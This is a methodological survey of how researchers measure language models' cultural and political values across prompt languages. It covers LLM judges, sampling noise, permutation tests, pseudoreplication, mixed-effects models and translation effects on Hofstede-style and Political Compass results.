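On Hofstede's dimensions, the average correlation between the models' unconstrained answers and Bangladesh's scores fell from 0.38 in English to −0.22 in Bengali. Kabir and colleagues point to short, poorly reasoned replies in Bengali, and blame limited training data and English-centred models. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, may also have read Bengali less accurately. But misreading can't be the only reason for the drop, because the correlation also fell, from 0.31 to −0.12, in the reversed multiple-choice format, which needs no judge.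 With only six dimensions, all these correlations are very uncertain.

### Debate statements in English and Chinese

A researcher can avoid judging replies in two languages by scoring the statements in advance. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used 281 claims from Kialo, an online debating site, that were relevant to at least one of Hofstede's six dimensions. Each claim had a score from −2 to 2 on every relevant dimension. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory counted as −2 on individualism, and disagreeing as 2.

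GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B argued for and against each claim in English and in Chinese, then agreed or disagreed with it. Negru and colleagues used the most common verdict from five runs. Since a claim has the same score in both languages, an error in that score cannot create a language effect when the verdicts are identical, but it can hide a real effect or reverse its direction.

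Most of the 24 combinations of model and dimension showed no significant difference between the languages. Negru and colleagues name as exceptions GPT-4.1 on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek on power distance (the acceptance of unequal power) and long-term orientation. DeepSeek's power-distance score fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese, although China scores high on this dimension. Its long-term orientation score changed by only 0.09, about as much as a single changed verdict would produce, so the significance of that change is doubtful.

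The lack of significant differences elsewhere is weak evidence that the models' values stay the same. GPT-4.1's score for indulgence changed by 0.32, which was not significant, although its smaller change of 0.26 in uncertainty avoidance was. Only 48 claims bear on indulgence, compared with 62 on uncertainty avoidance, and with so few claims a study can easily miss a moderate shift.

The scores came from the four models under test, which rated the claims in both languages. Four people from the United States and Europe checked 81 of the labels and confirmed about 95% of the relevance judgments. Their median ratings differed from the models' by 0.33 to 0.59 points, depending on the dimension. No Chinese speaker checked the Google translations of the claims and prompts, so mistranslated claims could have caused some of the differences between the languages or concealed others.

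Negru and colleagues also conclude that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. They compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, using only claims on which the two groups disagreed. Selecting those claims exaggerates the contrast, and the difference in prompt language could account for some of it. Across all the relevant claims, DeepSeek's power-distance score was close to those of the American models.

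### The morals that people and models draw from stories

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared models with people on the same free-text task. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and used software to translate each summary into all 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people each wrote a one-sentence moral, for a total of 588. The researchers replaced about 12% of the original submissions because they looked machine-written. Seven models wrote morals for the same texts, instructed to answer as a native speaker who grew up in the country.

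Wu and Piper compared the morals with three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two of the models worked in many languages, but the third worked only in English, so GPT-4o translated the morals for it first. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them.

The morals that two people wrote for the same story had an average similarity of 0.43 if they wrote in the same language and 0.42 if they wrote in different ones. The models' morals were more alike across languages, at 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.68 for GPT-4o. For a Dutch detective story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals.

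People disagreed almost as much with others who shared their language as with people who did not. This suggests that GPT-4o's uniformity is mainly a lack of the variation found among individuals, a narrower conclusion than Wu and Piper's, who see it as cultural flattening. Testing whether the morals GPT-4o draws from a story depend on the language would require comparing several morals in one language with those it gives in others. The study collected only one per story and language, so it has no noise floor for the models.

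Even the small human difference of 0.01 could come from the scorer, because an embedding model that places texts in the same language slightly closer together, whatever they mean, would produce the same difference. Separate results for the English-only embedding would help rule this out, though they would depend on GPT-4o's translations. The paper gives the p-value for the 0.01 difference as 0.054 in the main text and 0.005 in the appendix.

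### Human raters, repeated scoring and a second judge

The most direct check on a scorer is to have people rate a sample of the same replies in every language. Their ratings show how often the scorer is wrong in each language, and a researcher can then correct the recorded rates. In the invented Turkish example, (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) gives the true acceptance rate of 60%. Żatuchin recommends a sample that covers every language, type of prompt and score category, and several raters who follow written rules without seeing the automatic scores. A single accuracy figure for all languages, such as the 95.7% that Kabir and colleagues report, is not enough to make this correction.

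Studies that use human raters also need to ask them the right question. In a survey by Wu and Piper with more than 2,100 judgments, raters slightly preferred morals written by people who shared their language and region, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. Asking only which moral is better would therefore have missed the lack of variety in GPT-4o's morals.

Scoring the same texts before and after translation, in both directions, helps to distinguish a biased judge from a distorting translation. Suppose a judge gives German texts one point less than English texts with the same meaning. Translating a German reply into English will raise its score by a point, and translating an English reply into German will lower it by a point. If the translation softens strong opinions instead, scores will move toward the middle of the scale whichever way the text is translated.

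Using a second judge shows which results depend on the choice of judge. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for ten basic values, such as security and power, in the morals. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. Both judges found these values more often in the models' morals than in people's, and they ranked the values by frequency in a similar order (correlation 0.87). The comparison between people and models is therefore more reliable than either judge's percentages.

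Won and Hu (2026) compared judges more extensively in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They gave eight models 600 questions from an online forum about interpersonal problems. In native-language generation, the model read and answered a question in one of 12 non-English languages, then translated its answer into English. In persona prompting, it read the English question and answered in English after being told, for example, "You are a native Korean speaker." GPT-4o rated the style of the advice and how much practical guidance it gave.

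On average, persona prompting produced advice that was less concrete, less attentive to feelings and less useful for planning what to do, but the models differed widely. Compared with answers to plain English prompts, GPT-4o's score for practical guidance fell by 0.34 standard deviations with native-language generation and by 1.30 with a persona. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell more with native-language generation (0.23) than with a persona (0.15), and GPT-5.5's fell by nearly the same amount with each.

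Claude Sonnet 5 then rated three of the models' answers to 100 of the questions. Its ratings matched GPT-4o's on the direction of all five average differences in style and seven of the eight in practical guidance, with feedback on the user's behaviour the exception. For the style measures within each language, the two judges' ratings matched on 58 of 60 directions. They also matched on 12 of 13 directions for GPT-4o's own advice, so there is little sign that GPT-4o distorted the result by rating its own answers.

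Both judges read only English, so their accuracy can't vary by language. But only the native-language answers had been translated. If translation made advice sound more formal, both judges' scores would reflect that and still agree. Translating the persona answers into Korean and back before scoring would test for this, but Won and Hu's robustness checks cover only the translation of the questions, the wording of the persona and the choice of judge.

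Their other experiment avoids the problem because it doesn't use a judge. The models chose whether the user should confront the other person, withdraw, or try a less direct approach such as mediation, and a program searched each reply for one of three English labels.

| Condition | Confront | Less direct approach | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Question translated into another language and back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
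| Question in another language, reply in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| English question with native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

Models recommended confrontation less often when they read the question in another language, even if they replied in English. Translating the question and back did not have this effect, so meaning lost in translation is an unlikely explanation. A persona produced only about a third of the drop seen with native-language generation. Won and Hu did not ask speakers of the 12 languages what they would advise, so their results don't show which method is closer to those speakers' views.

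## Sampling variance and the number of answers needed

Won and Hu found that models recommended confrontation less often when working in another language than when working in English. But even two batches of replies to the same English questions would have given different percentages, because each answer is a random draw at any temperature above zero. If a model has a 60% chance of accepting a statement, it will accept it exactly six times in ten draws only about a quarter of the time. To be detected, a language effect has to be larger than the differences produced by this randomness.

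### How a distance turns noise into difference

Random errors in a signed measure, such as a difference between two averages, cancel out over many questions, but errors in a distance don't. A distance can't be negative, so it goes up when two batches of answers differ in either direction.

A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a model gives option i with probability pᵢ, and a researcher collects two batches of n answers to the same prompt. Let p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ be the shares of option i in the two batches. When the shares are close to pᵢ, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the batches is approximately

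JS ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ.

Each share has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so the expected value of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Dividing by pᵢ and adding up over k options gives 2(k − 1)/n, and therefore

expected JS ≈ (k − 1) / (4n).

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For a model whose answers have not changed, the expected divergence with four options is 0.075 nats (0.11 bits) for ten answers per batch and 0.0075 nats for 100. The corresponding JS distances are roughly 0.3 and 0.1.

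Asking more questions does not remove the bias caused by small batches of answers. Suppose the prompt's language has no effect. With ten answers per batch and four options, the average divergence over 100 questions would still have an expected value of 0.075 nats, with a standard error of only about 0.006. A researcher who tested whether this average differs from zero would therefore get a highly significant result.

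*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026), a paper on monitoring credit risk models, gives the same formula. For samples of different sizes m and n, it replaces 2/n with 1/m + 1/n. A national survey has more than a thousand respondents, so its 1/m is close to zero, and the noise in a model's distance from a country is about half the noise between two batches of model answers. The paper's simulation matches the predicted shape, but the average it reports for ten options and 500 draws per sample, 0.0023 nats, is half of what the formula gives and would fit samples of 1,000.

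The approximation is rough for small n. For ten answers per batch, an exact calculation gives 0.092 nats when the four options are equally likely, so the formula's 0.075 is too low. If one option has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the exact value is 0.020, because most batches contain none of the rare options. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise using the approximation only if every option has an expected count of at least five, and preferably with 400 or more answers per sample.

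These exact values also show why researchers can't subtract one constant from every distance. If a model spreads its answers more widely in Turkish than in English, two Turkish batches will be further apart than two English ones. More refusals in one language have a similar effect because they leave fewer answers to count. One remedy is to estimate the bias with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed answers. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) applies the bootstrap to JS divergence.

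### Finding the noise floor by shuffling

A permutation test estimates the noise floor without the approximation. The researcher collects n answers to each question in each language and calculates the average distance between the languages. Then, for each question separately, the researcher pools the 2n answers, deals them at random into two groups of n, and recalculates the average distance. The average over thousands of such shuffles is the noise floor. With B shuffles, the p-value is

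p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

The test is valid because, if language made no difference, any division of the pooled answers would be as likely as the one observed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure for any pair of prompts and any distance measure.

Suppose a model accepts a statement in seven of ten English replies and four of ten Turkish ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the language labels are shuffled at random among the 20 replies, 37% of shuffles produce a gap at least that large in either direction. With 70 acceptances out of 100 in English and 40 out of 100 in Turkish, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 produces such a gap. Researchers can still detect a consistent difference with ten answers per language if they test the average difference over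 many questions.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used the test on two Llama 3.1 models that made yes/no decisions about 100 medical cases. The study changed each case in four ways, for example by swapping the patient's gender or adding expressions of uncertainty, and drew ten answers per prompt. For many cases, all 20 pooled answers were the same. These cases contribute nothing to the test, and the number that did contribute ranged from 7 to 80.

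In 14 of 24 combinations of model, change and decision, the effect exceeded sampling noise. But in 12 of those 14, it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar number of tokens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrase comparison used different measures and a more demanding test, which may account for some of the drop from 14 to 2. Still, a shuffle test can only rule out chance variation in the sampled answers. It can't show that a shift came from the language rather than from an incidental change of wording.

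A small p-value does not mean a large effect. On one decision, swapping the patient's gender moved the two models' answers by almost the same amount, about 0.02 bits. The shift was significant only for the larger model; the smaller model's answers varied more from draw to draw. Comparing languages by counting significant results could be misleading for the same reason.

### When repeated answers are copies

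At temperature 0, researchers face the opposite risk, that repeated answers vary too little. Suppose a researcher asks 100 yes/no questions 20 times each in English and Turkish. The model answers yes to 52 questions in English and 56 in Turkish, switching from no to yes on seven and from yes to no on three. If all 20 replies to each question are identical, the researcher has 1,040 yes answers in English and 1,120 in Turkish, out of 2,000 each. A standard test of two proportions on these totals gives p = 0.01, whereas a test that counts each changed question once gives p = 0.34.

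This mistake is false replication, or pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many. Survey statisticians describe its cost with the design effect,

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of replies per question and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same question. Dividing the total number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. For exact copies, ρ is 1, so the 2,000 replies are worth 100. At a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth about 190.

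Answers at temperature 0 are not always identical. A server usually processes prompts from several users in one batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of this batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. The scores of possible next tokens then differ in their last digits. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this may change the output when the two highest scores are nearly equal. *GYROval* cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical once the software's calculations no longer depended on the batch.

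Such variation depends on what other users happened to send, so it is not a sample from the model's answer distribution. Repeating the prompt is a useful check on the software but doesn't add evidence about values.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove uncertainty about the average over questions. When the model is nearly undecided, temperature 0 selects whichever answer is slightly more likely, so the answers differ more from question to question. GYROval describes a true/false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

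At higher temperatures, repeated replies to one prompt can be independent draws from the model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that they are still not independent participants, because they all come from the same model. A thousand replies can give a precise estimate of how that model answers, but they are not a sample of a thousand respondents.

### What a confidence interval covers

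Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation over draws from variation over questions. For an answer A to question x,

total variance = variance over x of the average answer + average over x of the variance between draws.

More draws per question shrink the second term. Only more questions reduce the uncertainty that comes from the first.

For a language study, A should be the difference between a model's answers to the same question in two languages. Pairing the answers removes whatever makes a statement popular or unpopular in both languages. Wang shows how much pairing can help in comparisons of two models on 164 programming problems. If one model solves about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing with enough repeated answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

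Wang found that, after pairing, variation between draws was usually larger than variation between questions. That may not hold for values, because a change of language can affect one question strongly and another not at all. In Labat and colleagues' experiment, language gave almost five times as much information about answers to the question on jobs and talents as about answers to the question on men's right to scarce jobs. GYROval also cites an analysis by Żatuchin in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised the estimated reliability of a score only from 0.347 to 0.365.

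Researchers can calculate an interval by resampling draws, questions or models, and the choice determines what the interval covers.

| What the researcher resamples | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Draws within each question | New replies from the same model to the same questions | Other questions and other models |
| Questions, with their draws averaged | New replies and other questions of the same kind | Other models |
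| Models, with their answers averaged | Other models similar to those tested | Other questions |

An interval over draws is enough for a claim about particular questions, such as whether GPT-4o gives different answers to the World Values Survey in Hindi. A claim that its *values* differ in Hindi is about more than the questions in the survey, so it needs an interval over questions.

Claims about language models in general are the hardest to support. According to GYROval, the usual methods for grouped data need around 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Most of the studies described so far tested even fewer models. The models are not independent either, a problem that *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) also raises. Three versions of Claude provide less evidence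 about models in general than three models from unrelated developers.

### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad offer a single number for deciding whether an answer is stable enough to interpret. They asked 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. To measure sampling noise, they put one version of each prompt to a model ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). To measure sensitivity to wording, they used 30 versions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". For each model and question, they calculated

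noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed and σ_prompt are the standard deviations of the answers over seeds and wordings. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), excluding three in which a model refused to answer. It was above 1 on nine of ten questions for Yi-6B and on none for Qwen2.5-3B. Larger models were not necessarily steadier, since the ratio exceeded 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini. These figures, along with the shifts of up to 2.4 map units produced by tone alone, are a good reason to distrust a model's exact position on the map.

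The 42% figure depends on how Nguyen and Ahmad defined the ratio. They added σ_seed and σ_prompt as a deliberately cautious upper bound on the noise. Independent sources of noise combine as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller than their sum. Recalculating the ratio from the published values with this formula leaves about 37 of the 117 cases above 1, or 32%.

The open models answered the different wordings at temperature 0 but the different seeds at temperature 1, so the sum of their noise terms doesn't describe a study run at either setting. GPT-4o answered each wording once at its default temperature, so its wording noise already includes some sampling noise, which the ratio counts twice.

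For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error goes the other way. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded the model's seed noise as zero on every question because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed, so they call the model's ratios lower bounds. A seed makes a random draw repeatable, but researchers can measure how much answers vary without one by repeating a prompt at an ordinary temperature.

For a study of language, the bigger limitation is that the denominator measures differences between models. All the prompts were in English. The ratio would be high if 12 models gave similar answers, even if each could perfectly distinguish Turkish from English prompts, and an unstable model could pass if the models' answers were very different. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude's ratio was only 0.57, yet 25 of the 29 other wordings produced a different answer from the first.

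A version of the ratio for language studies would replace σ_culture with the spread of one model's average answers across languages, after subtracting the spread expected from noise alone. It would also use the noise in those averages, because the published ratio uses the noise in a single reply to a single wording. If the noise from a single wording equals the signal, averaging over 30 independent wordings reduces the ratio from 1 to about 0.18. Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 versions would reduce it less, because wordings that share a tone tend to shift answers in the same direction.

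### Putting all the sources of variation in one model

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates several sources of variation together. Suppose y measures how close model m's answers in language l are to those of country c on question q. A suitable model for the effect of a matching language would be

y = β₀ + (β₁ + u_q + v_m) · match + language_l + country_c + question_q + model_m + error,

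where match is 1 if c is a matching country for language l and 0 otherwise. (The formula is an illustration.) The language term allows for languages in which answers are closer to every country's, and the country term for countries that every model matches well. The coefficient β₁ is what a matching language adds beyond both, much like the remainder calculated earlier from Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's correlations.

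The question and model terms are random effects, meaning that the regression treats them as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread instead of fitting each one freely. The terms u_q and v_m let the effect of matching differ between questions and models. Without them, the regression would treat the effect of language as the same for every question and model, and a thousand replies to ten questions could make the estimate of β₁ look far more precise than it is.

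Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used a mixed-effects model to examine whether language models that are better at a language reflect its speakers' values better. They tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they prompted the models to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as divorce or the death penalty, and to summarise the ten interviews. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts and labelled each summary as for or against. The alignment score is the correlation across topics between the share in favour in the model's interviews and the share in favour in the survey.

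The regression had a random term for each model but none for questions or countries. It also included the model's self-consistency (the correlation between its scores on repeated questions) and a separate slope for ability in each combination of language and developer. For Gemma, greater ability in a language went with closer alignment in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive in English (p = 0.04), negative in Dutch (p = 0.004) and not significant in Danish or Portuguese.

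The Dutch result shows that a small p-value can rest on little evidence, in this case only three models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o average 71.7 and 71.4 on the Dutch tests, against 59.7 for GPT-3.5, so the slope is close to a comparison of GPT-3.5 with its two successors. The random term accounts for a model that aligns better in every language, but not for one that aligns better only in Dutch. The analysis can therefore count repeated Dutch runs of the same three models as independent evidence about the slope.

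Each model received 300 prompts per language, of which 111 to 299 produced usable replies. Spread over 35 topics, that gives about three to nine replicates per topic. Each reply describes ten imaginary citizens, but the model wrote them together, so they are not ten independent draws.

Self-consistency was the strongest predictor of alignment, with a coefficient of 0.62. This may be mostly an effect of noise, which lowers a score's correlation with anything else by a factor equal to the square root of the score's reliability. If a model's true correlation with Danes is 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.25 at a reliability of 0.25 and 0.40 at a reliability of 0.64, without any difference in values. All the models were less consistent than resampled survey data, which scored 0.66 to 0.84. The abstract of the published version, in which Rystrøm and colleagues add a third family of models,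 omits the claim about self-consistency but keeps the main conclusion that better language skills do not reliably bring closer alignment.

A second analysis, an ordinary regression without random effects, compared each model's alignment with the United States and with the countries where people speak the prompt language. Rystrøm and colleagues found a bias toward American values in all six models in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. This analysis measures how close a model's answers are to each country's, not whether they shift with the prompt language, because it doesn't, for example, compare Danes' answers with the model's answers in English.

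### Choosing the numbers of questions, wordings and draws

If a study uses Q questions, W wordings of each and n draws per wording in both languages, the variance of the average shift is

σ_Q²/Q + σ_W²/(QW) + σ_D²/(QWn),

where the three σ's are the standard deviations of the shift over questions, wordings and draws. A pilot study can estimate them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using pilot data from the models themselves, because their answers often vary less than people's.

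Suppose the true shift varies by 20 percentage points from question to question and by another 10 from wording to wording, and the model splits almost evenly between yes and no on yes/no questions. The table shows ways to divide 1,200 answers per language.

| Questions | Wordings per question | Draws per wording | Standard error of the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 60 | 5.4 points |
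| 20 | 20 | 3 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 12 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 points |

Extra questions help most, because each one also brings a new wording and new draws. Extra wordings seem to add little here, but the formula assumes that wording affects each question independently. An instruction placed before every question, like Nguyen and Ahmad's combative tone, can shift all the answers in one direction, and adding questions doesn't average out this shift. A study therefore needs several versions of any shared instruction, even with hundreds of questions.

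Estimating distances between distributions takes more draws than estimating averages. With four options, about 110 answers per question and language reduce the expected divergence between samples from identical distributions to 0.01 bits, in line with Libovický's advice to collect at least 100. Researchers who can read a model's option probabilities directly don't need draws, though those probabilities may not match what the model would write. At temperature 0, researchers should ask each prompt once and spend the rest of the budget on more questions and wordings.

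For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% level, the standard error can be at most the shift divided by 2.8. The design with 100 questions and four wordings could therefore detect a shift of about 8 points. Detecting a 3-point shift would require about 350 questions, even with unlimited draws and wordings. If the claim concerns only the 100 questions in the study, the first term drops out, and four wordings with 14 draws each would be enough, for a total of 5,600 answers per language for each model.

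## Translation and wording as rivals to language

Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, and a model may be responding to the wording. The Turkish free-speech question from Durmus and colleagues differed slightly in meaning from the English one, and collecting more replies would have made the results more precise without correcting that difference. Even a faithful translation is only one of many possible wordings, and a model's answers can change with the wording within a single language.

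### When a scale label changes strength

Survey researchers call a questionnaire measurement-invariant if people with the same underlying attitude answer it in the same way, whichever version they receive. If X is the answer and θ the attitude, this means that for every option x

P(X = x | θ, language) = P(X = x | θ).

A question that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. People who hold the same view then answer it differently in the two languages.

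Translating a scale label can be enough to make answers differ between languages. Suppose support for a statement is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among both English and Dutch speakers. English speakers tick "strongly agree" if their support is at least 7. The Dutch label is *volledig eens* ("completely agree"), which sounds stronger, so Dutch speakers tick it only if their support is at least 8. The top option then gets 30% of the English answers and 20% of the Dutch ones, so Dutch speakers look more moderate even though their opinions are the same.

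In one experiment in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner found that people chose the stronger label more often, contrary to this example's assumption that they avoid stronger labels. They gave 218 Dutch speakers 16 unrelated statements and randomly labelled the ends of the scale with either *sterk* ("strongly") or *volledig* ("fully"). Most people rated *volledig* as the stronger word, yet those who saw it chose the ends of the scale for 4.4 statements on average, compared with 3.1 for those who saw *sterk*. This is probably because *volledig eens* is an everyday expression in Dutch and *sterk eens* is not. In a second experiment, with 982 English and French speakers, people again chose the ends more often when the labels were more familiar, while the strength of the label had no significant effect.

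Weijters and colleagues also analysed a survey of 13,520 people in 17 European regions. In Belgium, French speakers saw *tout à fait d'accord* and chose the ends of the scale 0.68 times as often as the options next to them. Dutch speakers saw *volledig eens*, a rarer phrase relative to plain "agree", and chose the ends only 0.44 times as often. Across the regions, the familiarity of the labels, estimated from search-engine hits, accounted for 46% of the variation. Culture may also have contributed, since the labels were not randomly assigned. These studies tested only people, but familiar labels might also influence a language model's answers, because it learns from text which phrases are common.

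Differential item functioning can also hide a real difference. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) surveyed people in two languages about AI agents in online dating. The language groups seemed to have almost the same attitude to being approached by other people's agents. But on two of the seven questions, English respondents needed a more favourable attitude than the other group did before they moved off the lowest answer, and this cancelled out a real difference in attitude. Once the analysis allowed for this, the English group was somewhat more favourable.

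### How surveys translate, and what machines leave out

The European Social Survey (ESS), which compares attitudes across European countries, tries to prevent such problems before the interviews begin. National teams translate a British English questionnaire into every language that at least 5% of their country's population speaks as a first language. They follow a procedure called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation.

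Under the *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022), at least two translators work into their mother tongue, preferably each translating the whole questionnaire independently. They then discuss their versions question by question with a reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design, and an adjudicator settles what they can't agree on. The team pretests the result and records its decisions.

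Dorer prefers this to back-translation, in which another translator turns the text back into the original language for comparison. A translator working alone may overlook regional differences, or choose words that people write but don't say. A literal label can also pass back-translation even though it sounds unnatural. The labels in the 17-region survey still differed in familiarity after an agency had back-translated them. Other problems come from the original questionnaire, so ESS teams also translated drafts into Italian, German and Polish while the English text could still change.

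Many studies of language models replace this procedure with a single machine translation. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation* (Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, 2025) compared the two approaches on 26 survey questions, translated into German by GPT-4o mini and by a human team. For "extremely" in "extremely important", the team wrote *äußerst*. GPT-4o mini always wrote *extrem*, which in German often suggests something radical or excessive. It preserved the strength of most other labels, but left out feminine forms of job titles and translated some instructions too literally.

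Five German-speaking specialists generally preferred the human translations, but they were unanimous on only five of the 26 questions, and they judged the machine's version better on five. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas had deliberately chosen questions that are hard to translate. Machine translation can therefore be good on the whole, but without a review, an occasional poor word choice like *extrem* will go unnoticed, and it could affect every question that uses the same scale.

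Official translations avoid many of these errors, which is a strength of the multilingual corpus that Labat and colleagues used. But survey teams pretest their translations on people, not on language models, and an official questionnaire usually has only one wording in each language.

### Sixty-two statements in three languages

Researchers can test how much a language effect depends on wording by varying the wording within one language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri did this with the Political Compass in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Helwe and colleagues had earlier found that changing the language scattered models' positions on this test about two and a half times as widely as assigning them a nationality. But their questionnaires were machine-translated, so the translations could have caused part of the effect.

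Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large on the official English, Spanish and French versions of the questionnaire. Each model completed it four times per language at temperature 0.5, rating each of the 62 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" in a separate conversation. Eighteen statements count toward an economic score and 43 toward a social one. Lower economic scores are more left-wing, and lower social scores are more libertarian.

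All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but their positions changed. GPT-3.5 moved furthest, from −5.7 on the economic axis in English to −3.5 in Spanish and −0.9 in French. To check whether a few statements caused the shifts, the researchers recalculated each shift 10,000 times with statements drawn at random from the questionnaire. Thirteen of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages) were robust, meaning that the middle 90% of the recalculated values excluded zero.

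Four or five of the ten pairs of models were in a different order in Spanish and French than in English. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average, so the English ranking was a poor guide to the others. But small changes in score could have reordered the English ranking, because the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the English economic axis.

Mistranslation explains little of the shift in stated values between languages. Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the English and Spanish statements and flagged ten that differed in meaning. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any robust shift between the two languages. They then used DeepL, a machine translation system, to produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. Although the wording changed in 55 of the 62 Spanish statements, 12 of the 13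 robust shifts remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which weakened from −1.7 to −1.2. Six other shifts became robust.

The official translations therefore can't be the only cause of the shifts. But this test used the same English answers as the first one, so any quirk in the English wording affected both tests.

### What rewording changed

The next test reworded the English too. DeepL translated each official version into German and back, which changed 53 of the English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. The table shows the differences in economic scores. Positive numbers mean the model was further right in Spanish.

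| Model | Spanish − English, official | Spanish − English, new Spanish translation | Spanish − English, both reworded | Spanish − French, official | Spanish − French, both reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

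With the official wording, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but the difference disappeared after rewording. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 showed almost no difference with the official wording, but after rewording they were 1.0 to 1.9 points further left in Spanish, and all three shifts were robust. A researcher with only the reworded questionnaires would have concluded that Spanish makes most models more left-wing.

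Most of the change seems to have come from the English wording. Rewording altered the gap between Spanish and English by 1.3 points on average, but the gap between Spanish and French by only 0.4. Within English, it moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. The average change on this axis across all five models was at least 1.0 point, which is larger than the average difference of 0.8 points between the official Spanish and English versions.

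Other shifts depended less on the wording. GPT-3.5 scored further right in French than in English with the official questionnaire (by 4.8 points), the new translation (5.6) and the reworded versions (2.6). GPT-4o and Mistral Large scored 1.7 to 2.4 points more libertarian in French in all three cases.

Comparing the answers to individual statements would not have revealed the problem. Across all models, the average answers before and after rewording correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. The correlation can stay high even when small changes in the same political direction add up to a large change in the total score.

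### A different questionnaire, a different direction

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also gave the models another political test, from the website IDRlabs. The answers again differed between languages, but not in the same way as on the official Political Compass. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large were further left on economic questions in Spanish than in English, while GPT-3.5 did not shift to the right as it had on the Political Compass. Only Mistral Large moved left on both tests.

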